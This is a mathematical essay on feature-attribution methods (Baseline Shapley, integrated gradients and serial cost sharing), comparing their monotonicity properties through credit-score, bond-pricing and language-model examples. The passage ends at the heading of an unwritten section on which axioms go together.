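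A ceiling on the output is the simplest way to make one feature's attribution fall when another feature increases. For example, suppose the model is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and the baseline is (0, 0). At (0.5, 1), feature 2 contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so it gets 0.75 and feature 1 gets 0.25. If feature 1 increases to 1, either feature alone reaches the ceiling, so each gets 0.5. Feature 2's attribution has fallen by a third, although neither its value nor the model's output has changed.

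Chen uses a similar model to argue that demand monotonicity may not always be desirable. Let the predicted risk be $\min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\ 0.3)$, where $x_1$ counts payments more than two months late and $x_2$ counts those between one and two months late. With one of each, the risk just reaches the 0.3 ceiling, and the attributions are 0.2 and 0.1. Chen suggests that once further late payments no longer raise the predicted risk, it would be natural to treat all late payments alike. With two of each, both attributions would then be 0.15, so the attribution to $x_1$ would fall from 0.2.

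This isn't a counterexample to demand monotonicity, which compares only explicands that differ in one feature, because both counts have changed. It is still reasonable to ask why additional payments should raise an attribution when they don't raise the predicted risk. If the applicant goes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), for example, the risk stays at 0.3, but the BShap attributions move from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.05.

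One answer is that three long delays would reach the ceiling by themselves, but one would not. It seems fair for an explanation to reflect this if the comparison is with someone who has no late payments. If the question is what has changed since last year, Chen's suggestion of using the applicant's earlier record as the baseline is better. With (1, 1) as the baseline and (3, 1) as the explicand, both attributions are zero.

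Although other attributions can move either way, they can't gain on the feature that rises. Chen doesn't discuss this guarantee, but we can derive it by subtracting one Shapley formula from another. For any two features $i$ and $j$, the payoffs of coalitions that contain both or neither cancel, and what remains is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \bigr).$$

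When $x_i$ rises in a model that is monotonic in feature $i$, the payoff $v(S \cup \{i\})$ can't fall. The payoff $v(S \cup \{j\})$ doesn't change, because feature $i$ is at its baseline value there. So $\phi_i - \phi_j$ can't fall either, for any other feature $j$, even if the model isn't monotonic in $j$.

In the capped example, the difference between features 1 and 2 rises from −0.5 to 0. In the toy score, a second missed payment raises the difference from 0 to 2.

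This may be more useful to a lender than demand monotonicity itself, because lenders usually give reasons for refusal as a ranked list. If missed payments have the largest attribution, they will still have the largest after the applicant misses another one, as long as the lender ranks by signed attribution and keeps the same baseline. The changes in all $n$ attributions add up to the change in the output, and no other feature's attribution rises more than feature $i$'s, so feature $i$'s attribution rises by at least $1/n$ of any increase in the output.

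### Why a scatter plot can slope the other way

A dependence plot shows a feature's attributions across a whole data set. Each row is a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. The dots need not rise from left to right, even if the model is monotonic.

Take the model $x_1x_2$ with non-negative features and a baseline of (0, 0), so that each feature gets half the product. Feature 1 gets an attribution of 2 in a row with values (1, 4), but only 1 in a row with values (2, 1). In a scatter plot of feature 1's attribution against $x_1$, the dot further to the right is therefore lower. This does not violate demand monotonicity, because $x_2$ also differs between the rows. If we hold $x_2$ at 4 and raise $x_1$ from 1 to 2, the attribution of feature 1 rises from 2 to 4. If we hold $x_2$ at 1, it rises from 0.5 to 1.

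Something like this could happen in credit data. If people who have missed many payments stop applying for new credit, they will have few applications for their missed payments to interact with. The dots could then slope downwards even though every applicant's own curve slopes upwards. Colouring the dots by the number of applications would help reveal this, but only if applications are the feature responsible.

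If the feature doesn't interact with any others, its attribution rises with its value as long as every row uses the same baseline. The model then contains a separate term $h(x_i)$, and the attribution is $h(x_i) - h(x'_i)$ in every row, so plotting attribution against feature value gives a single rising curve. If the baseline varies between rows, the attribution can fall as the feature rises. For the model $f = x_1$, a row with value 2 and baseline 0 gets 2, while a row with value 3 and baseline 2 gets 1.

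To see the relationship that the theorem describes, one has to take a single row, vary one feature and recompute the attribution each time.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, draw curves of this kind for financial models, where the curvature matters as well as the direction. A model has diminishing returns in a feature if its output rises with the feature but the slope never increases. Chen and Gao ask that the attribution divided by the distance from the baseline should then not increase as the feature moves further away. For two values $x_i > x_i^* > x'_i$, with everything else fixed, the requirement is

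$$\frac{\phi_i(x_i)}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{\phi_i(x_i^*)}{x_i^* - x'_i}.$$

For increasing returns, the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose each further missed payment raises the toy score by less, so that the score becomes $2\sqrt{x_1} + x_2 + x_2\sqrt{x_1}$. An applicant with one missed payment and two applications still scores 6, and the attribution to missed payments is still 3. With four missed payments, they contribute 4 if added first and 8 if added second, so their attribution is the average, 6. Quadrupling the number of missed payments therefore doubles their total attribution but reduces the attribution per missed payment from 3 to 1.5.

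Chen and Gao prove that BShap always behaves this way, but their printed proof treats the model's output as zero whenever the feature is at its baseline value. Shifting a model can make its output zero at the baseline, but that doesn't make it zero at the other hybrids. For example, an applicant with two applications and no missed payments scores 2 here.

Comparing chords avoids the problem. In each context, the chord is the straight line from the curve's point at the baseline to its point at $x_i$, and its slope is the feature's marginal contribution divided by $x_i - x'_i$. If the curve bends downwards, the chord gets flatter as $x_i$ increases, both below and above the baseline. The per-unit attribution is the weighted average of these slopes, so it can't increase. This argument also works for curves with kinks.

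The same thing happens when the output falls as a feature rises. A bond that pays a fixed sum $c$ after $T$ years is worth $ce^{-rT}$ today, which falls as the interest rate $r$ rises, but ever more slowly. Investors call this curvature convexity. If the bond pays 100 in ten years and the baseline rate is zero, a rate of 5% gets an attribution of about −39.3, or −7.9 per percentage point. A rate of 10% gets about −63.2, or −6.3 per point. The attribution becomes more negative, as it should, and the loss per point shrinks because of the convexity.

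Chen and Gao also tested this on neural networks they trained on about 124,000 records from 2008 to price stock-index options. For one option, they raised the index from 1,300 to 1,500 and held the other inputs and the baseline fixed. Theory predicts that as the index rises, the price of a call option (a right to buy) rises at an increasing rate and the price of a put option (a right to sell) falls at a decreasing rate. The BShap attributions for the index followed both patterns.

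Averaging does not preserve every shape. If the output has a single peak in each context but the peaks are in different places, the average of the curves can have two peaks. The attribution can therefore appear to show two best values for a feature that has only one in any given context.

### When features are words

The proof of demand monotonicity needs only two possible values of a feature, one of which gives at least as high an output as the other in every context, so the feature need not be a number. Chen and Guo use this to extend the result to text, where only some pairs of values can be ranked. For instance, "strong" is clearly more favourable than "weak", but it is hard to say whether it is more favourable than "solid", so the theorem does not apply to that pair.

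Their example uses FinBERT, whose scores run from −1 to 1. The baseline sentence reports a "financial statement for this year" with no adjective, and gets −0.04. The two explicands report "strong" or "stable" earnings for this quarter:

| Adjective | Score of the sentence | Attribution of the adjective | Attribution of "earnings" | Attribution of "for this quarter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
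| stable | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The scores of the two sentences differ by only 0.07, but the adjectives' attributions differ by 0.38. The full sentence is one of four contexts, since "earnings" and "for this quarter" can each be present or replaced by the baseline wording. Its weight is 1/3, so it accounts for only about 0.02 of the difference in attributions. In the other three contexts, "strong" must score about 0.5 higher than "stable" on average. This fits Chen and Guo's explanation that "stable" is vague by itself and sounds like good news only with "earnings".

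Replacing "stable" with "strong" also has a large cross-effect in the table, cutting the attribution of the unchanged word "earnings" from 0.34 to 0.05. "Strong" alone brings the score close to its maximum of 1, so "earnings" can add little, much as in the capped examples.

Chen and Guo also give a version of diminishing returns for words. Since "stable" and "strong" have no numerical distance between them, they compare steps instead of per-unit attributions. If, in every context, the step from "stable" to "strong" adds no more to the output than the step from no adjective to "stable", the same must be true of the attributions. Here the steps in the attribution are 0.57 and 0.38.

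These numbers agree with the theorems, but they weren't guaranteed to, because nobody constrained FinBERT to score "strong" above "stable". Chen and Guo assume that it does so in every context. For this pair of sentences, one could check that assumption by scoring eight hybrids, four with each adjective.

They print all the outputs for another example, so we can check this ourselves. BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, estimates the probability that a company belongs to the technology sector from a one-line description. Adding "AI" to "a leading marketplace" raises the probability from 0.24 to 0.82, and adding it to "a leading lending marketplace" raises it from 0.05 to 0.56. Because "AI" raises the probability in both contexts, its attribution must be positive, and it is about 0.55. "Lending" lowers the probability in both contexts, and its attribution is about −0.22.

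## Does the more important of two features receive the larger attribution?

With BShap, the more important of two features gets the larger total attribution if it is at least as far from its baseline as the other feature is from its own. The less important feature can still get the larger attribution per unit of distance from its baseline. Chen considers this a serious defect, though there is a reasonable case against that view.

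### What "more important" means

Suppose a model is individually monotonic in features $i$ and $j$, and feature $i$ ought to matter more. We can compare adding an amount $c > 0$ to feature $i$ with adding the same amount to feature $j$:

$$f(x_i,\; x_j + c,\; x_{\text{rest}}) \le f(x_i + c,\; x_j,\; x_{\text{rest}}).$$

Strong pairwise monotonicity requires this inequality for all values of the features. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires it only where $x_i = x_j$.

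Chen illustrates the weak version with admission to a graduate programme in science or engineering, where applicants take a maths test and a verbal test. If an applicant's two scores are equal, extra points in maths should help more. But an applicant with an excellent maths score and a very poor verbal score might gain more from extra verbal points, because schools often set a minimum score.

The strong version suits late payments because one more payment over two months late (a long delay) should raise the predicted risk at least as much as one more payment between one and two months late (a short delay), whatever else is on the record. For models that predict reoffending, *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* gives felonies and misdemeanours as another strong pair. Its example of a weak pair is recent and older missed payments.

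The toy credit score, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, satisfies only the weak version. When the two counts are equal, an extra missed payment adds more points than an extra application. But for someone with three missed payments and no applications, another application adds 4 points and another missed payment adds 2.

For yes-or-no features, the two versions coincide, because the only possible comparison starts with both features at "no".

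### Total attributions

We can compare the attributions of features $i$ and $j$ using the difference formula derived earlier, in which $\phi_i - \phi_j$ is a weighted sum of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$ over the sets $S$ that contain neither feature. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to estimate Shapley values with fewer calculations when pricing people's data.

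The weights add up to 1 over all sets $S$, so the difference between the attributions of $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average of differences in output. Each term compares a hybrid in which $i$ has switched but not $j$ with one in which $j$ has switched but not $i$, and the two hybrids match in every other feature. If the first hybrid always has the higher output, feature $i$ gets the larger attribution. Chen and Guo state their theorem for words in this form.

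With two features, the difference between the attributions equals the difference between the model's outputs with each feature alone. In Chen and Guo's description of "a leading AI lending marketplace", the language model's probability that the company belongs to the finance sector is 0.03 with "AI" alone and 0.82 with "lending" alone, a difference of 0.79. The attributions are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending", which also differ by 0.79. The probability for the full description, 0.33, does not affect this difference.

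Now suppose the model has strong pairwise monotonicity. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the distances of the two features above their baselines, with $d_i \ge d_j \ge 0$. For every setting of the other features,

$$f(x'_i,\; x'_j + d_j) \le f(x'_i + d_j,\; x'_j) \le f(x'_i + d_i,\; x'_j).$$

The first step uses strong pairwise monotonicity, and the second uses individual monotonicity in feature $i$. So no term in the average can be negative, and $\phi_i \ge \phi_j$. The baselines can differ because only the distances matter.

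*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025), a later paper by the same author, also requires this order of total attributions when the baseline is zero and the more important feature has the larger value. The printed condition omits the necessary assumption of individual monotonicity. For example, in the model $-x_1 - 2x_2$, adding to $x_1$ always gives a higher output than adding the same amount to $x_2$, so $x_1$ is more important, but at (3, 1) its attribution is −3 and that of $x_2$ is −2.

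If the more important feature has moved less from its baseline than the other feature, either one can receive the larger total attribution. That seems right, because one long delay needn't outweigh four short ones.

Weak pairwise monotonicity is enough if the two features have equal explicand values and equal baseline values. Let both baselines be $b$ and both features move by $d$. Each term is then a comparison of $f(b+d,\, b)$ with $f(b,\, b+d)$, and the first is at least as high by definition because both features start from $b$. Both features also move the same distance, so the order per unit is correct too. Chen proves this for a baseline of zero by pairing up coalitions, and notes that the two baseline values need to match.

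An example from Chen shows what happens when they don't match. Let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(4.5 - x_1) + x_2(4 - x_2),$$

with both features limited to the range from 0 to 2 and an explicand of (2, 2). We can read $x_1$ as maths and $x_2$ as verbal skill. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 5 and 4. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per unit, so verbal skill comes out ahead on both counts.

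The model adds two separate effects, so any method that satisfies efficiency, linearity and dummy gives the same numbers, and BShap is not the cause. The second baseline already includes the part of the maths scale where improvement helps most. Chen points out that something similar can happen if the baseline is the average admitted student, who is already good at maths. Verbal skill may then explain more of the difference from that student, even if maths matters more in general.

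### Attributions per unit

Chen's main objection to BShap concerns strong pairwise monotonicity and attributions per unit. The requirement is

$$\frac{\phi_i}{x_i - x'_i} \ge \frac{\phi_j}{x_j - x'_j}$$

whenever the model is strongly monotonic in $i$ over $j$ and both features are above their baselines. The counterexample is the score $\log(1 + 10x_1 + 9x_2)$, where we can take $x_1$ to be the number of long delays and $x_2$ the number of short ones. The applicant has four long delays and one short delay, and the baseline has none.

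| Delays present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| four long | 3.71 |
| one short | 2.30 |
| four long and one short | 3.91 |

The long delays contribute 3.71 if they switch first and 1.61 if they switch second, so their attribution is the average, 2.66. The short delay contributes 2.30 if it switches first and 0.20 if it switches second, so its attribution is 1.25. The long delays correctly receive the larger total, but each one gets only 0.67, which is less than the short delay's 1.25.

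The score rises steeply at first and then levels off. In the rectangle of hybrid inputs, the short delay's first edge starts where there are no other delays, so the steepest part of the curve is attributed to that delay alone. Its second edge comes after all four long delays, where the curve is flat. The four long delays switch as a block, so even when they switch first, the steep part of the rise is divided among them.

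This has little to do with severity. If we change the 9 to a 10, both kinds of delay affect the score equally, but the attributions per delay are still 0.66 and 1.31. The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent this because the applicant has different numbers of the two kinds.

Diminishing returns don't always have this effect. Let $s$ be the total number of delays and the score be $10s - s^2$, for up to five delays. Each delay adds less than the one before, but four long delays get an attribution of 20 and one short delay gets 5, so both types get 5 per delay. The slope of this score falls at a constant rate, so the average of the slopes at the start and end equals the slope in the middle. The logarithm's slope falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so that average is higher than the slope in the middle.

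Such curves are hard to avoid in credit scoring. In a purely additive model, strong pairwise monotonicity guarantees the order per unit, because even the shallowest slope for long delays is at least as steep as the steepest slope for short delays. But *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* shows that if the effect of long delays ever drops to zero in such a model, short delays can't have any effect at all. A sensible model in which late payments gradually stop adding risk therefore needs an interaction between the two counts, and interactions make the BShap order unreliable. Chen also found a reversal in a model fitted to real credit data.

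### Is the order per unit a fair demand?

Chen argues that an applicant who saw these figures would wrongly conclude that longer delays do less harm. In the model, adding a long delay to any record does more harm than adding a short one.

However, 0.67 is an average over four long delays, while 1.25 is the figure for a single short one. The figure for long delays is low because there are more of them. If the applicant had one delay of each kind, the long one would get 1.55 and the short one 1.45. Chen and Gao's requirement for diminishing returns says that a feature's attribution per unit mustn't rise as the feature moves further from its baseline, so we should expect some decline. This doesn't settle the question, though, because integrated gradients satisfies both requirements.

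The comparison also needs a common unit. Nobody would rank the attribution per missed payment against the attribution per dollar of income. Counts of late payments do have a common unit, so the demand seems fair here if somebody is going to read the figures per delay. A lender who only ranks total attributions gets the right order in this example, but dividing BShap attributions is not a sound way to tell applicants how much each late payment counted against them.

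One alternative is to treat every delay as a separate player. The log example would then have five players, and each long delay would get 0.79 and the short one 0.74. The difference formula shows that this order holds for any model with strong pairwise monotonicity, because each term compares adding one long delay with adding one short delay. Every hybrid also has a whole number of delays.

This version loses demand monotonicity. Suppose a score is 1 for applicants with at least one delay of each kind and 0 otherwise. If an applicant has one of each, the long delay gets 1/2. If the applicant has a second long delay, the two long delays together get only 1/3, because a long delay completes the pair only when the short delay comes first in the ordering.

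### Recoding the counts

Another option is to change the features. Instead of counting long and short delays, a lender could record all delays, $a$, and long delays, $b$. The model becomes

$$g(a, b) = f(b,\; a - b),$$

where $f$ takes the long count first and the short count second. Raising $b$ while $a$ stays fixed turns short delays into long ones. Strong pairwise monotonicity of $f$ means that this can't lower the output, so $g$ is individually monotonic in $b$. It is also individually monotonic in $a$, because raising $a$ while $b$ stays fixed adds short delays.

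This derivation converts a comparison between two features into a condition on one feature, and BShap handles such conditions well. If the applicant has at least as many long delays as the baseline, the attribution for $b$ can't be negative. It also can't fall when a short delay becomes a long one. We can read the attribution for $b$ as the extra risk from severity, and the attribution for $a$ as the risk from the number of delays.

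However, the recoding changes the attributions, even though the model's prediction for the applicant stays the same. The log score becomes $\log(1 + 9a + b)$, with explicand (5, 4). Before the recoding, long delays received 2.66 and short delays 1.25. Now all delays receive 3.07 and long delays 0.85. Unit invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only changes to one feature at a time.

Other ways of re-expressing features can also change attributions substantially. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested the widely used SHAP software on census data. With the same classifier, grouping ages into 12 bands cut one person's attribution for age from 0.99 to 0.37.

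A more serious problem is that one of the hybrids is impossible. When only $b$ switches, the record has four long delays but no delays in total, which would mean minus four short delays in the original features. The log formula still gives a plausible value, $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, but a neural network would have to extrapolate, and a monotonicity constraint that covers only possible records wouldn't apply.

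The long-delay count adds 1.61 if it switches first and only 0.08 if it switches second. Almost all of its attribution of 0.85 therefore comes from this hybrid, a record that cannot exist.

With a baseline of zero, the lender can avoid the problem by always switching $a$ before $b$. The attributions are then 3.83 for the number of delays and 0.08 for severity. Using a fixed order is still demand monotonic but not symmetric, and severity gets credit only for what it adds once all the delays are present.

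### Switching related features together

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use the same recoding to argue that a lender should explain late payments as a group. In their group version of BShap, each group is a single player, and all its features switch at once. With one group $G$ and one other feature $k$, the group's attribution is

$$\phi_G = \tfrac12\bigl(v(G) - v(\varnothing)\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(v(G \cup \{k\}) - v(\{k\})\bigr).$$

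Chen and colleagues propose four requirements for a group's attribution. It should not change when a linear recoding mixes features within the group or when a ratio replaces one of them. It also should not decrease when a monotonic feature in the group increases or when a unit moves from a less important feature to a more important one, as when a short delay becomes a long one.

Adding up ordinary BShap attributions can violate all four. In each of the following examples from Chen and colleagues, the output is a probability, the baseline is zero, and there are two features in the group and one outside it.

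| Change | Sum of the two BShap attributions | Group BShap |
|---|---|---|
| Recode short and long delays as all delays and long delays | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Replace retained earnings with their ratio to total assets | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Raise one monotonic feature from 2 to 4 | 1.33 → 1.17 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Turn three short delays into long ones | 1.25 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

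In the first example, the applicant has 40 long delays and no short ones, and the feature outside the group is 20. Either the long delays or the outside feature can push the probability almost to 1 alone, so each gets half. After the recoding, three features can do this, so each gets a third, and two of them describe delays. (The recoded values should be 40, 40 and 20, not 20, 20 and 20 as printed, but the result is the same.)

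The ratio example has a technical flaw. With a baseline of zero, the ratio of earnings to assets is 0/0, and the calculation works only if we define that as zero.

Group BShap passes the first two tests because it takes the group's values either all from the explicand or all from the baseline. Any reversible recoding within the group therefore leaves the hybrids unchanged. Taking the values together also rules out records with more long delays than total delays, unless the explicand or the baseline is already such a record. In the other two tests, the change affects only hybrids in which the group has switched. The output can't fall on any of these hybrids, so the weighted average of their outputs can't fall either.

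The third example can occur even though BShap is demand monotonic. When one feature in the group increases, its attribution rises from 0.67 to 0.83, but the attribution of the other feature in the group falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The feature outside the group lowers risk, and its attribution goes from −0.33 to −0.17. The probability stays close to 1.

Chen and colleagues read the two group features as information about late payments and call the fall in their sum absurd. The fall is less strange given that the outside feature now offsets less risk, so the group's sum has to fall to keep the total the same. Still, a lender who publishes one figure for late payments would struggle to explain why it fell after another missed payment.

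Chen and colleagues also trained a model on public credit data, constrained so that longer payment delays counted for more. When they changed one delay from 30–59 days to 60–89 days, the total BShap attribution for late payments fell.

They recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic, and always grouping features with strong pairwise monotonicity. But a group's attribution doesn't show how the features within it rank. To get separate attributions that add up to the group's, they use the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which each group's features switch consecutively. However, if the two delay counts are the only features, these are the same orders that BShap uses, so the log example again gives 0.67 per long delay and 1.25 for the short one.

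## How does integrated gradients differ, and can one method satisfy every requirement?

Integrated gradients (IG) ranks long and short delays correctly by attribution per delay, whereas BShap reversed their order for the log score. IG changes all the features together gradually instead of switching them one at a time. However, it does not satisfy demand monotonicity. A short argument shows that no efficient and linear method satisfying dummy can guarantee both the correct per-delay order and demand monotonicity.

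### A diagonal instead of edges

IG follows the straight line from the baseline to the explicand. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the input is $x' + t(x - x')$, and the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

The partial derivative is the slope of the output in feature $i$ alone. The integral averages this slope along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved. By the chain rule, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

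For the toy credit score, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) consists of the points $(t, 2t)$. The slope for missed payments is $2 + 2t$, which averages 3, and the feature increases by 1, so its attribution is 3. The slope for applications is $1 + t$, which averages 1.5, and the feature increases by 2, so its attribution is also 3.

BShap gave the same figures. Feng and colleagues show that the two methods agree for additive models, for plain products of different features, and therefore for sums of the two. They can differ when an interaction is nonlinear in one of its features. For $x_1x_2^2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, BShap gives each feature 1/2, while IG gives the first 1/3 and the second 2/3.

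BShap's routes follow the edges of the rectangle of hybrid inputs, while IG's route is the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi relate the two by splitting each feature's change into many small steps and computing Shapley values with each step as a separate player. Each random order of the steps traces a zigzag across the rectangle. As the steps get smaller, nearly all the zigzags stay close to the diagonal, and for a smooth model the result approaches IG. Treating each late payment as a separate player in the log example was a coarse version of this. It gave 0.79 for each long delay and 0.74 for the short one, compared with 0.80 and 0.72 under IG.

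The cost-sharing counterpart of IG is Aumann–Shapley pricing, which comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 theory of games with infinitely many tiny players. *Cost sharing*, a paper on cost functions with kinks, describes these prices as extending average-cost pricing to several products, and mentions an application to telephone rates in 1978. If all users draw on the same good, everyone pays the average cost per unit. The two towns that ordered 9 and 16 megalitres at a joint cost of 50 would each pay 2 per megalitre, for totals of 18 and 32, compared with 20 and 30 under Shapley–Shubik.

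### What the diagonal preserves

Average individual monotonicity follows from the formula. If the model is monotonic in a feature, its slope in that feature is never negative, so the average slope can't be negative either. A feature at or above its baseline therefore can't get a negative attribution.

Chen's proof for the order per unit is almost as short. Suppose the model has strong pairwise monotonicity in feature $i$ over feature $j$. Take the inequality that defines it, subtract the original output from both sides, divide by the added amount $c$ and let $c$ shrink to zero. The slope in feature $i$ must be at least as steep as the slope in feature $j$, everywhere. Dividing an IG attribution by the feature's distance leaves only the average slope, so

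$$\frac{IG_i}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{IG_j}{x_j - x'_j} = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right) dt \ge 0.$$

The proof works because IG measures the slopes for both features at the same points, whereas BShap measures them along different edges, one of which may be in a steeper region. The inequality also holds if one of the features is below its baseline, a case that Chen's statement leaves out.

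In the log example, the score along the straight line from the baseline to four long delays and one short one is $\log(1 + 49t)$. At every point on this line, the slopes for long and short delays are in the ratio 10 to 9. Integrated gradients therefore gives 3.19 of the total score of 3.91 to the four long delays and 0.72 to the short one, or 0.80 and 0.72 per delay. BShap gave 0.67 and 1.25 per delay.

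Chen also compared the methods on a neural network trained on public credit data, with strong pairwise monotonicity built in for three counts of late payments. When each count was between 0 and 2, IG always kept the order. BShap reversed it for a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one payment 60–89 days late.

### Where an attribution falls as its feature rises

Chen uses a counterexample to demand monotonicity from Friedman and Moulin. The model is $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ for non-negative features, and its output is set to 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The output never falls when either feature rises. The table keeps $x_2$ at 1.

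| $x_1$ | Output | IG, feature 1 | IG, feature 2 | BShap, feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Only feature 1 changes, and the output rises, but feature 1's IG attribution falls by almost two thirds. Feature 2's attribution rises by more than the output does.

Raising $x_1$ tilts the diagonal, which moves the whole path. On the line to (9, 1), feature 1 is always nine times as large as feature 2, and in that region the output hardly depends on feature 1. BShap avoids this because raising $x_1$ extends the edge along feature 1, so the new edge contains the old one.

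The minimum of two features is an even starker case. Take a baseline of (0, 0), fix $x_2 = 1$, and raise $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1. IG's attribution to feature 1 falls from 0.9, the whole output, to 0, because feature 1 is the smaller feature all along the line at first and feature 2 is the smaller one afterward. BShap always splits the output equally, so its attribution to feature 1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5. At $x_1 = 1$, IG is undefined because the line runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives don't exist.

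Chen and Gao found a similar failure with the bond formula $ce^{-rT}$. If the principal $c$ and the interest rate $r$ both start from zero, the attribution to the rate is

$$IG_r = c\left(e^{-rT} + \frac{e^{-rT} - 1}{rT}\right).$$

They set the whole baseline to zero, but the formula is correct only if the maturity $T$ stays fixed. The attribution should become more negative as the rate rises. It does when $rT$ is small, because the formula is then close to $-crT/2$. When $rT$ is large, the formula is close to $-c/(rT)$, so the attribution moves back towards zero as the rate rises.

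Chen and Gao suggest that this could happen for long-term bonds at very high rates, and mention American inflation in the 1980s. In fact the attribution turns around at $rT \approx 1.79$, which for a thirty-year bond is a rate of only about 6%. For a principal of 100, the figures are:

| Rate | Price | IG, rate | BShap, rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40.7 | −25.3 | −29.7 |
| 6% | 16.5 | −29.8 | −41.7 |
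| 12% | 2.7 | −24.3 | −48.6 |

The principal and the rate grow together along the diagonal. If the final rate is high, the bond is nearly worthless by the time the principal is large, so a further rise in the rate can lower the price only slightly. The failure occurs only when both features differ from the baseline. If only the rate differs, IG attributes the whole change in price to it.

Chen and Gao also report that IG fails for a neural network that prices put options. They varied the stock index from 1,220 to 1,320, with the baseline index at 1,250. A put loses value as the index rises, so the attribution to the index should fall throughout. It did with BShap but not with IG. They blame the strong curvature of an option's price when the index is close to the strike price, at which the holder may sell.

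That explanation is doubtful. When IG is applied to the Black–Scholes formula, the standard theoretical price, with the same inputs, its attribution falls by at least a third of a point for every index point across the whole range. The formula's curvature is far too weak to reverse that direction. The reversal more likely comes from kinks or other irregularities in the fitted network.

There is a simple condition under which IG is safe. Chen and Gao prove that if a feature has increasing returns, meaning that the output rises with the feature and the slope never decreases, IG is demand monotonic in that feature. Differentiating the IG formula shows why:

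$$\frac{\partial IG_i}{\partial x_i} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt + (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 t\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,dt.$$

The slope is never negative in a monotonic model, so neither is the first term. With increasing returns, the second term isn't negative either for a feature above its baseline, which is the case they consider. Below the baseline the distance is negative, so diminishing returns are needed to keep the second term from being negative. Call options meet the increasing-returns condition when the index is above its baseline, since their value rises with the index at an increasing rate.

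Diminishing returns are more typical of credit scores, but they cause a failure only when the second term outweighs the first. That never happens for the log score, so IG's attribution for long delays rises with each additional one.

### Moving together, stopping separately

A method that follows a different single route preserves demand monotonicity. In *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992), Moulin and Shenker proposed a rule for users who share one good, and Friedman and Moulin extended it to users who demand different goods. All demands rise from zero at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches its full amount while the others continue. Each user pays for the cost increases that their own rising demand causes.

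The two towns would first rise to 9 megalitres each. Those 18 megalitres cost 42.4, which they split equally, and Town B then pays the remaining 7.6 to get from 9 to 16. Moulin matches each cost-sharing method with a way of rationing a good that is in short supply:

| Cost-sharing method | Rationing rule | Town A pays | Town B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | in proportion to orders | 18.0 | 32.0 |
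| Shapley–Shubik | one town in full, then the other, in random order | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Serial | equal amounts, up to each order | 21.2 | 28.8 |

The serial rule is demand monotonic because increasing a user's demand doesn't change the path before the point where that user would previously have stopped. The user's attribution up to that point stays the same, and any later contribution is added to it. For the model $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ with $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 to 9 increases its serial attribution from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.65.

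The serial rule also satisfies group demand monotonicity, which BShap does not. This property requires that when several users raise their demands, they do not all pay less. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) uses it to characterise the serial rule. To see why the rule satisfies it, take the group member with the smallest original demand. Nobody in the group had stopped before that member did, so the route up to that point is unchanged, and the member can't pay less than before.

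*On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing* (2004) reports that both Shapley–Shubik and Aumann–Shapley fail this test. A small example shows how BShap can fail it. Suppose a score is 1 if the applicant has at least two late payments, long or short, and at least one recent credit application, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is zero for all three features. If the applicant has one long late payment, one short one and one application, all three are necessary, so each feature gets 1/3. If the applicant instead has two long late payments, two short ones and one application, either kind of late payment is enough by itself. Each kind's attribution falls to 1/6, and the application's rises to 2/3. The attributions to both kinds of late payment have halved even though both counts doubled. Demand monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes to one feature at a time.

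The problem with the serial rule is that its charges depend on the units used. If Town A's order is recorded in tens of megalitres, it becomes 0.9, and Town A finishes before Town B has drawn one megalitre. Town A then pays 28.6 instead of 21.2.

Towns can use the same unit, but missed payments and income have no unit in common. If income is measured in dollars, missed payments finish changing when income has moved by only a few dollars, so the rule amounts to switching missed payments first. If income is measured in millions of dollars, income would usually finish first.

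The serial rule can get the order per unit wrong even when features share a unit. In the log example, it gives 0.62 per long delay and 1.42 for the short one, a bigger reversal than BShap's.

### Which axioms go together

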